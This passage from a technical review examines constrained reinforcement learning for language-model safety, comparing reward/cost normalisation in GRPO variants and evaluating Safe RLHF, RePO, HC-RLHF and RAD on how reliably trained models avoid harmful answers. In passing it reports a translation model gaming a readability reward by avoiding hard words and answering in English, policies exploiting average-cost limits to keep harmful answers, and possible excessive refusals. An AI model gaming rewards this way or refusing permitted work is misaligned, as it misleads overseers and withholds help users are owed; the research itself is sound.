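$$\sigma_S^2 = \sigma_R^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,C).$$

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the consequence through effective weights. Let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be the reward and cost after subtracting each one's group mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. GRPO's advantage is then

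$$A = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C.$$

Suppose four responses have rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and costs (1, 0, 1, 0). Reward and cost each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated, so $\sigma_S = 0.5\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increases the cost's effective weight from 0.71 to 0.95 and reduces the reward's from 0.71 to 0.32. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from normalising reward and cost separately before combining them.

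| Reward | Cost | Mix first, λ = 1 | Mix first, λ = 3 | Normalise first, λ = 1 | Normalise first, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.26 | −2 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 2 |

At λ = 3, cost still counts three times as much as reward under both methods, and the advantages differ only by a constant factor. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes that in GRPO generally, the division changes the size of each group's gradient but not its direction.

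The distortion appears when a batch contains different kinds of prompts. On a harmless question, all four responses might have the same cost. The cost then has no effect on the advantages, and mixing first gives the reward an effective weight of 1 whatever λ is. At λ = 3, a unit of standardised cost on the first prompt should count three times as much as a unit of standardised reward on the harmless one, but it counts only 0.95 times as much. At λ = 100 the ratio is still only 1.00, because the advantages in every group have a standard deviation of 1. Raising λ therefore does little to make the policy give up reward on harmless prompts to reduce cost on dangerous ones.

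The opposite error occurs in a group where the rewards are equal and only the costs differ. Any λ above zero then gives the cost its full weight, so λ = 0.01 has the same effect as λ = 10.

A third case is a dangerous request for which helping and causing harm are the same thing, so $R = C$ for every response. The combined score is then $(1-\lambda)R$. At λ = 1 reward and cost cancel, so the score is correctly zero for every response. But normalising the combined score gives an advantage of $+Z_R$ at λ = 0.99, which pushes the policy at full strength towards complying, and $-Z_R$ at λ = 1.01, which pushes it at full strength towards refusing. Normalising reward and cost before combining them gives $(1-\lambda)Z_R$, which passes smoothly through zero.

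If $R$ and $C$ are nearly equal, the combined score at λ = 1 contains only the small differences between them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. If the standard deviation is 0.05, they become 20 times larger. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this amplification of noise as one reason to normalise rewards separately.

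### Constrained GRPO and its theorem

Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and constraint terms before weighting and combining them. In their method, Constrained GRPO, each constraint $k$ has an indicator cost $C_k$, which is 1 if a response breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses may break it. As in the video game experiments, the weights $\lambda_R$ on the reward and $\lambda_k$ on the constraints are a softmax of adjustable numbers $z_R$ and $z_k$, so they add up to one.

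Their Theorem 4.1 describes how the policy update responds when one of these numbers changes while the sampled group stays fixed. Let $\psi_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$. Let $N_R$ be the group average of $(R_i - \bar R)\psi_i$ and $N_k$ the same average for cost $k$. Ignoring clipping, the update from mixing first is

$$u_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\lambda_R N_R - \sum_k \lambda_k N_k}{\sigma_S}.$$

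The theorem states that

$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{mix}}}{\partial z_k} = \lambda_k\left(\frac{\partial u_{\text{mix}}}{\partial \lambda_k} - \sum_j \lambda_j \frac{\partial u_{\text{mix}}}{\partial \lambda_j}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial u_{\text{mix}}}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\,u_{\text{mix}},$$

where $j$ runs over the reward and all the constraints. In words, raising the weight on a constraint strengthens the push against that cost, and it also rescales the whole update, because the shared divisor changes.

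We can simplify the theorem. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes the numerator and the divisor of $u_{\text{mix}}$ equally, so the sum over $j$ is zero. Writing the result next to the one for normalising first gives

$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{mix}}}{\partial z_k} = \lambda_k\left(-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\,u_{\text{mix}}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial u_{\text{sep}}}{\partial z_k} = \lambda_k\left(-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_{C_k}} - u_{\text{sep}}\right).$$

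Raising the weight on cost $k$ makes both updates push harder against that cost and also adds a multiple of the existing update. With normalising first, that multiple is −1 for every prompt, because the weights must sum to one. With mixing first, it depends on how closely cost $k$ tracks the combined score in that prompt's group, so raising the weight shrinks the updates from some prompts much more than others.

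Girgis and colleagues conclude that changing one multiplier under mixing also alters the relative contribution of the reward and the other constraints. This is true across a batch, because the divisor differs between prompts, but not within a single group, where the reward and the other constraints share a divisor and so keep their ratio.

### What separate normalisation optimises

Normalising reward and cost separately before combining them doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Take λ = 1.5 and a group of two responses, one with reward 3 and cost 1, the other with zero for both. The combined scores are 1.5 and 0, so the Lagrangian favours the first response. Normalising separately turns both the reward and the cost into +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. The first response's advantage is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and training favours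 the second, because normalisation discards the fact that the gap in reward was three times the gap in cost. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, treats the same property as a benefit, because responses with equal weighted sums can get different advantages, which gives the policy more detailed information. In a constrained problem, however, this property changes the objective.

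With right-or-wrong rewards, indicator costs and large groups, Bay and Yearick's result implies what that objective is. If $p_x$ is the probability of earning the reward on prompt $x$ and $q_x$ the probability of breaking the rule, normalising first trains the policy to raise the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x} \;-\; 2\lambda\arcsin\sqrt{q_x}.$$

Standardising the costs gives rare violations more weight than they have in the Lagrangian. A single violation among 16 responses gets a standardised cost of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each violation when there are eight.

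Constrained GRPO still updates λ from the plain violation rate, so normalising first doesn't stop the method from meeting the constraint. But the policy may earn less reward than another policy that also meets it, and the final λ is no longer the shadow price of harm.

Dropping the division and using $S_i - \bar S$ would avoid both distortions. Except for clipping, the updates would then follow the Lagrangian at the current λ. Their size would grow with λ, but dividing by 1 + λ can control this. Girgis and colleagues' driving and arithmetic comparisons don't include this option.

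### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

The first test was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid the lava that covered 20% of the squares, and keep its battery above 10%. The limit for each kind of violation was 1%, and each method was trained on 512,000 episodes with five random seeds.

Mixing first drove both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the learned constraint weights were small. When normalisation came first, the rates rose towards the limit, the agent reached the goal more often, and results varied less between seeds. So in this test the mixed version met the constraints but was more cautious than necessary. With fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 was enough to make the mixed version avoid lava almost completely. We would expect this if many groups had equal rewards but different amounts of lava, because normalisation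 then cancels the size of any positive weight.

In the driving test, the error went in the opposite direction. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned car trajectories. The main reward covered progress and comfort. Three constraints required 99% of trajectories to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and the harder stage 2 uses synthetic scenes where the car starts slightly out of position. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any trajectory that breaks a rule.

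| Method | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | In drivable area, stage 1 | No at-fault collision, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| Tuned fixed weights, mix first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.967 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalise first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.890 |
| Moving weights, mix first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.868 |
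| Moving weights, normalise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.721 |

Normalising first did better with both fixed and moving weights, but the fixed-weight runs left the model worse than it was before training. With moving weights, the choice of normalisation made a difference of 0.031 in stage 1 and 0.080 in stage 2.

The training curves show why. With mixing first, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the main reward fell almost to zero. Yet compliance stayed below its target throughout, and the car's progress kept increasing for much of the run. Groups without violations could explain this. With 16 trajectories per group, if 1% of trajectories break a rule, at least 85% of groups contain no violation of it. When every trajectory in a group obeys all the rules, mixing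 first gives progress and comfort an effective weight of 1, however small their nominal weight has become, whereas normalising first gives them only the nominal weight.

For the third test, Girgis and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and giving an integer. The required rate of correct answers was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on model size. One comparison method was GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed for several rewards with fixed weights, and which also normalises each reward first. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems and, in brackets, the average length in tokens.

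| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 (347) | 0.642 (753) | 0.891 (328) |
| GDPO | 0.629 (297) | 0.770 (330) | 0.768 (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, mix first | 0.640 (247) | 0.751 (335) | 0.731 (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, normalise first | 0.712 (293) | 0.802 (350) | 0.887 (257) |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than mixing first at every size, and the gap was widest for the largest model. That model probably solves many problems in every attempt. Correctness doesn't vary across those attempts, so mixing first rewards brevity at full strength, which fits the drop to 120 tokens. The models met their correctness targets on the training problems, but all of them fell short on the test problems.

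The driving and arithmetic scores are reported without the variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The pattern across three different tasks is better evidence than any one score.

### Other evidence on when to normalise

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied fixed weights and showed that when rewards are combined before normalisation, the one with the largest standard deviation dominates the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before combining them makes both correlations 0.71. In an English-to-Japanese translation task, the two rewards measured accuracy and readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult words, and in one example it answered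 in English instead of Japanese. A GPT model rated its translations above the starting model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalised separately.

A shifting safety weight λ can partly correct such an imbalance, because it keeps rising while a neglected constraint is violated. Differences in scale therefore probably matter less in constrained training than results with fixed weights suggest. But a larger λ can't fix the problem of groups without violations, so those results don't overstate that problem.

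Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO loses information. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, it gives the same advantages whether the better response earns one more reward than the other or two more. In tool-calling tests averaged over five runs, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the division without normalising anything else gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. The simplest remedy may therefore fail, although correctness scores in that test ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. An adaptive weight could have raised the emphasis on format.

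GDPO also shows that a weight can have little influence even after separate normalisation. On mathematics problems, halving the weight on a length limit only slightly changed the share of overlong answers, because keeping to the limit was much easier than answering correctly. The share clearly rose only when the weight fell to a quarter. If the same is true of safety, λ may have to change a lot before the policy changes, which would make overshooting more likely.

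Hu and colleagues keep $S_i - \bar S$ but divide it by the square root of the sum of the correlations between the weighted rewards. For one reward and one cost with correlation ρ, we find that this divisor is $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ for any λ above zero. Because the divisor doesn't depend on λ, tripling λ in the four-response example triples the cost's contribution to the advantage, and the update still follows the Lagrangian within each group. But the divisor approaches zero as ρ approaches 1, so dangerous requests on which helpfulness and harm coincide could produce very large advantages.

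In coding tests, CorrGRPO had a higher average pass rate than both GRPO and GDPO for all four model sizes. GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. Separate normalisation therefore doesn't always raise the pass rate much. All the weights in these tests were fixed, so it is unknown how CorrGRPO behaves when λ changes.

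*SafeDojo* (2026) trained a robot arm to avoid obstacles, using video predicted by a learned model of the world. It applied Constrained GRPO's separate normalisation with a moving weight. The arm completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. With obstacles in new positions, the rates were 49.6% and 49.5%. In a test on one task, freezing the weight lowered collision-free success only from 48% to 46%, while overall task success rose from 60% to 68%.

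The starting weight mattered far more. Safe success was 38% when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and the published settings let the weight fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a weight that started at 0.6 is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates. SafeDojo used separate normalisation successfully, but it includes no run that mixed the signals before normalising, and it gives little evidence that moving the weight helped.

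### Comparisons with a learned critic

PPO-Lagrangian, which has a learned critic, did much worse than Constrained GRPO on arithmetic with the 3-billion-parameter model, answering 64.2% of questions correctly against 80.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model it was slightly ahead, at 89.1% against 88.7%. In driving, it scored lower on the easier stage (0.737 against 0.774) but higher on the harder one (0.536 against 0.516).

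The driving result is evidence about separate critics, not about lag in a mixed critic, because that PPO-Lagrangian run had a separate value head for the reward and for each constraint. The run used a GAE decay of 0.95 and a discount of 0.99 per token, so for a token 100 places before the end, the observed score had a weight of only 0.2%. The policy relied almost entirely on the value heads for such tokens and still achieved the best stage 2 score of any trained model, so any errors these critics made didn't prevent good results.

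For the arithmetic test, Girgis and colleagues mention only "a learned value function", which could be mixed or separate. The poor 3-billion-parameter result may not come from biased value estimates. That model's answers averaged 753 tokens, and only 75.9% had the right format, compared with 88.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One unstable or badly tuned run could produce these results, so the gap isn't evidence of lag.

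*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports a larger gap in a setting that should be hard for critics. The controller managed the engine and battery of a simulated hybrid vehicle over 3,605 steps and had to finish with the battery near a target charge, so a violation became known only at the end, as with a language model's cost. A method without a critic kept to this limit 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian.

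That method differs from PPO-Lagrangian in more than the missing critic. It combines the penalties with the reward before normalising, but sets a minimum for the divisor to keep it from approaching zero. After normalising, it subtracts a further penalty from every trajectory that misses the target, adapting the penalty's size to how often the controller succeeds. Normalisation doesn't rescale this added penalty, so the penalty keeps its strength however widely the other scores vary. Rownak and colleagues found that performance depended on both this penalty and the moving multiplier, so removing the critic can't account for the whole gap.

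## How reliably trained models meet the safety constraint

A finished model can give harmful answers for reasons unrelated to value heads or learning speeds. The average cost can be under the threshold while many individual answers are harmful, the cost model can misjudge answers, and users can write prompts that training never covered.

### Safe RLHF's results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. When people compared answers side by side, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons against Alpaca-7B, respectively.

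The moving multiplier can't be the only cause of the improvement, because much else changed between rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. The human labels, the reward and cost models, and the cost threshold also changed. The evaluation set included a tenth of the attack prompts, held out from training, so it partly tested the final model on kinds of attack it had been trained against.

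Two further comparisons show how much the labels and the cost model matter. In one, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the other, a safety classifier's output replaced the cost model's score. Both versions improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The cost models classified responses as safe or harmful with 95.62% accuracy in round one, 84.54% in round two and 85.88% in round three. Each round had its own test data, which probably became harder once the attacks began, so the drop doesn't show that the later models were worse. When ranking two responses by harmfulness, the cost models matched the human ranking 74% to 76% of the time. Crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, so some of the cost models' errors probably come from inconsistent labels.

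A cost model may be less accurate on the trained policy's responses than on its own test data, because training favours responses with low cost scores, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. The 2.45% figure doesn't have this problem because people labelled the responses.

### Why a safe average allows harmful answers

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and 90 of the answers have a cost of −5 each while the other 10 have a cost of +10 each. The average cost is −3.5, which meets a threshold of −3 even though 10% of the answers are harmful. Because the average is below the threshold, λ falls, and further training can make the policy more harmful if that increases reward. With these costs, the harmful share could rise to 13.3% before the average reached −3.

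The scale of the cost scores makes the problem worse. Part of the loss that Dai and colleagues used treats the sigmoid of the cost, $\sigma(C)$, as the probability that a response is harmful. A cost of −5 then means a probability of about 0.7%, and −15 means less than one in a million. Moving a harmless response from −5 to −15 barely changes the risk, but it lowers the total cost by 10, enough to offset a harmful response with a cost of 10. If the harmless answers in the example had a cost of −15, the average could meet the threshold with 48% of answers harmful.

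More generally, if costs never fall below $-L$ and the average is at most $-m$, the strongest guarantee about the share of harmful answers is

$$\Pr(C > 0) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{L}.$$

With $L = 20$ and $m = 3$, this allows up to 85% of answers to be harmful.

Using the same λ for every prompt also leaves some dangerous requests under-penalised. Suppose complying with one request earns 6 more reward than refusing and adds 15 to the cost. Ignoring the KL penalty, training favours compliance whenever λ is below 6/15, or 0.4. If easy prompts keep the average cost under the threshold at λ = 0.3, λ won't rise to 0.4, so training will still favour complying with this request.

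### Penalising each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, called this problem "safety compensation" and tested for it directly. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made the model only a little safer. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under Rectified Policy Optimization. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds. They counted unsafe responses with the same cost model used in training, so the responses failed by the same measure that the average constraint used.

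Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), requires every response to have a cost of at most zero, which is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C(x,y))\bigr] = 0.$$

A harmless response counts as zero here, however low its cost, so it can't offset a harmful one. Certifiable Safe RLHF also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging the costs, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

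Each RePO update has four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the cost model sorts them into safe and unsafe.
2. For safe responses, training only tries to raise the reward.
3. For unsafe responses, training uses the reward objective minus λ times the cost objective, divided by 1 + λ.
4. λ rises in proportion to the batch average of $\max(0, C)$, up to a ceiling.

λ never falls, so it isn't an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory assumes that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, but the average of $\max(0, C)$ can't be less than zero. A language model also gives every possible response some probability, so a long enough run would keep producing violations until λ reached its ceiling. For Alpaca-7B, λ could range from 1 to 15 with a learning rate of 0.1. If the average of $\max(0, C)$ stayed at 1, λ would cover that range in 140 updates.

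The results below include the fixed-weight method SACPO:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, by the training cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
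| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs far below the limit of zero, yet the cost model rated 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, RePO's average cost was only slightly lower than Safe RLHF's, but its share of unsafe answers was less than half as large. We would expect this if RePO mainly removed the most harmful answers. The reward model also rated RePO's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's for both starting models.

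The GPT-4o figures are much lower than the cost model's, which reflects a change of prompts as well as a change of judge. The cost model scored answers to Safe RLHF's test prompts. GPT-4o scored answers to 100 of those prompts and 418 others, which covered hateful speech, malicious instructions, controversial topics and physical safety.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the new penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of the penalty alone. On Llama, they scaled RePO's reward objective by 0.05 and its cost objective by 1, so in unsafe responses a unit of cost counted 20λ times as much as a unit of reward. They list no such scaling for Safe RLHF, and its policy learning rate was 40% of RePO's. On Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the published first-round Safe RLHF model, which was trained without any of the later attack data.

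RePO has separate critics, so its value estimates can't lag behind λ, but it depends more on its critics than Safe RLHF does. At $g = 1$, errors in a critic's baseline normally cancel on average, but only if every response contributes to the gradient in the same way. RePO uses the cost advantage only for responses that turn out to be unsafe, so the errors no longer cancel. If the cost critic predicts a cost of 6 and an unsafe response has a cost of 2, the cost advantage is −4, and the cost term makes that response more likely. This can happen even when the critic's prediction is accurate.

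SACPO's average cost on Llama was 4.12, above the limit, although Peng and colleagues used the same trade-off setting that SACPO's developers had used on Alpaca-7B. A fixed weight that works for one model can therefore fail on another. Biased value estimates can't have caused this failure, because SACPO doesn't use a value head.

### Testing the finished model on held-out prompts

Training can only estimate average cost from a sample of responses, so a model may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts for a final test. The trained model answers $m$ held-out prompts, and the test computes an upper bound on average cost:

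$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of these answers and $s$ their standard deviation. The number $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If $U$ is at or below the threshold, the algorithm returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

With 4,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 6, the margin is 0.12. For a limit of zero, a model with an average cost of −0.2 passes and one with an average of −0.1 fails. With this margin, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most about 10%. The bound is approximate because it assumes the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. The printed algorithm compares the raw costs with zero, so an implementation needs to subtract the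 limit from the costs first.

To make candidates likely to pass, training uses a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations to be at or below the threshold. $K$ is larger for smaller batches. With a batch size of 64 and the other numbers unchanged, the published formula gives a $K$ of about 0.69, so the average has to be about 4.1 below the threshold. A useful control would be Safe RLHF with its threshold lowered by the same amount. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the stricter target, which any Lagrangian method could adopt.

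HC-RLHF never broke the safety limit in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a threshold of zero and 1,000 resampled prompts per trial. This result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the method allows. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model in practice.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B at five thresholds, with one run of each method per threshold. Both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. One run per threshold is too few to estimate a failure rate, and without knowing how λ changed during training, we can't tell whether Safe RLHF needed more training time or a higher safety weight. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in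 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

HC-RLHF has no value head, so biased value predictions can't affect it. Instead, it compares each response with another response to the same prompt. Its safety guarantee still applies only to average cost as the cost model measures it. Chittepu and colleagues trained that cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. A ranking loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. A cost of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and keeping the average below zero doesn't guarantee any particular level of harm.

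The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is 8 on adversarial prompts and −4 on all others. If 5% of test prompts are adversarial, the overall average is −3.4, well below a limit of zero. But if more than a third of users' prompts are adversarial, the same model exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

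### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of two whole distributions. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for a model whose costs are lower than the original model's throughout the distribution, from its least harmful responses to its most harmful. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of a model's responses stay at or below. The constraint is

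$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where κ is the required improvement and $w(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. A developer can weight all parts equally, give more weight to the most harmful responses, or count only those responses.

With equal weights, this constraint is weaker than a limit on the average cost, because it counts the parts of the distribution that improved but ignores those that got worse. Suppose the original model's four responses have costs of −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the new model's have costs of −26, −22, 2 and 10. The first two improve by 20 each, which averages 10 over the four and meets a requirement of κ = 10. But the most harmful response got worse, and the new average of −9 would fail a limit of −10. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no part of the distribution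 gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training. Counting only the most harmful responses avoids the problem in this example, because improvements in the other responses no longer count.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with seven weightings and three random seeds each, with κ = 10 for RAD and a threshold of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model used in training classified answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini then compared RAD's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training for either method.

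| Weighting | Safe answers (± standard deviation) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One point in the distribution | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Most harmful responses only | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
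| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, with almost no variation between seeds. RAD with equal weights scored slightly lower, as we might expect from its weaker constraint, and the versions that emphasised harmful responses mostly scored higher than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage. The version that counted only the most harmful responses differed from Safe RLHF by less than the variation between seeds, and the reward model gave it a lower helpfulness score.

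These results support putting more weight on the worst answers, but the shares of answers rated safe don't directly estimate harm. The paper describes training the cost model with the standard ranking loss, so a cost of zero again has no fixed meaning. RAD also has no value head, so its gains don't come from better value estimates.

### Independent reruns of Safe RLHF

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained three newer models with Safe RLHF to compare with their own method. They measured harmlessness on 900 prompts from three public datasets and helpfulness on another set of prompts. The cost scores come from the unified cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds.

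| Model trained with Safe RLHF | Average cost | Harmlessness, by GPT-4o | Helpfulness, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.04 | 7.48 | 5.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.44 | 8.44 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.69 | 8.47 | 3.40 |

All three models had average costs below zero, although Mistral would not have met the −3 threshold used in Safe RLHF's later rounds. The cost model rated Mistral the most harmful of the three, while GPT-4o rated it the least harmful. GPT-4o also rated Mistral much less helpful than the Llama models, and less helpful than the same base model trained with any of the other four methods compared. Excessive refusals could produce this pattern, as could poor-quality text that is neither useful nor dangerous.

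Reward Soup, one of the other methods, trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and then averages their parameters, so it has no moving safety weight. GPT-4o rated Reward Soup's models more harmless than Safe RLHF's in all three cases, and the cost model did so in two. A method can therefore reach a low average cost without a moving weight. Which method looks safest can depend on the judge, however. A third judge, the Perspective API, gave Safe RLHF the highest harm score of the five methods on both Llama models, although the differences were small.

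In their reruns, Peng and colleagues and Liang and colleagues used different prompts and cost models, but both groups found average costs well below zero on Llama 3.2 3B. Safe RLHF also met a limit of zero on that model in HC-RLHF's comparison. It therefore seems able to meet a moderate limit on average cost repeatedly, but the evidence on strict limits comes from only two runs, with limits of −9 and −12.

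### How each study checked the constraint

Only Dai and colleagues plotted λ during training, and only they had people label whether finished models' answers were harmful. The other studies relied on automated judges.

| Study | Who or what judged harm | Number of runs | Information about λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Safe RLHF | People, GPT-4 and a unified cost model | One model per round | Path for the first round |
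| Peng and colleagues, RePO | Training cost model and GPT-4o | Five seeds for training curves; no variation given for final scores | Allowed range |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF | Training cost model and GPT-4 | 30 at a threshold of zero; one at each of five thresholds, including zero, in a second test | No path or final value with the main results |
| Chittepu and colleagues, RAD | Training cost model and GPT-4o-mini | Three seeds | No path or final value with the main results |
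| Liang and colleagues, reruns | Unified cost model, GPT-4o and Perspective API | No variation given with the scores | None with the scores |

The missing λ values matter because different runs can produce the same average cost. If λ settled at a moderate value, the policy and λ probably reached a balance. If λ was still rising when training stopped, or had reached its ceiling, a longer run might have produced a different model. A run whose cost was swinging above and below the limit could also produce a model that happened to meet it.

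### Weighing the causes of unsafe answers

Averaging is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Peng and colleagues found high rates of unsafe answers in models that met the average constraint. They used the same cost model for both measurements, so cost-model error can't explain the mismatch, and biased value estimates aren't needed to explain it. RePO had a lower rate of unsafe answers at a similar average cost, which also supports this explanation, although its other settings differed too.

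There is also good evidence that cost models make errors, but the size of the error in a trained model is uncertain. The cost models misclassified between 4% and 15% of responses in Safe RLHF's tests, and different judges ranked the rerun models differently. No study in the table reports both human labels and scores from the training cost model for the same answers from a finished model. Such a comparison would show how often training had led the model to give harmful answers that the cost model scored as safe.

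Prompt shift is a likely cause too. Researchers working on Safe RLHF kept finding prompts that defeated a model already trained for safety, so they added new attacks in rounds two and three. Safe RLHF also did badly on Certifiable Safe RLHF's adversarial prompts, though the choice of judge may explain some of that result. The problem can also arise without fine-tuning. Chittepu and colleagues, whose inference-time method calibrates λ once for a frozen language model, warn that calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and those in deployment.

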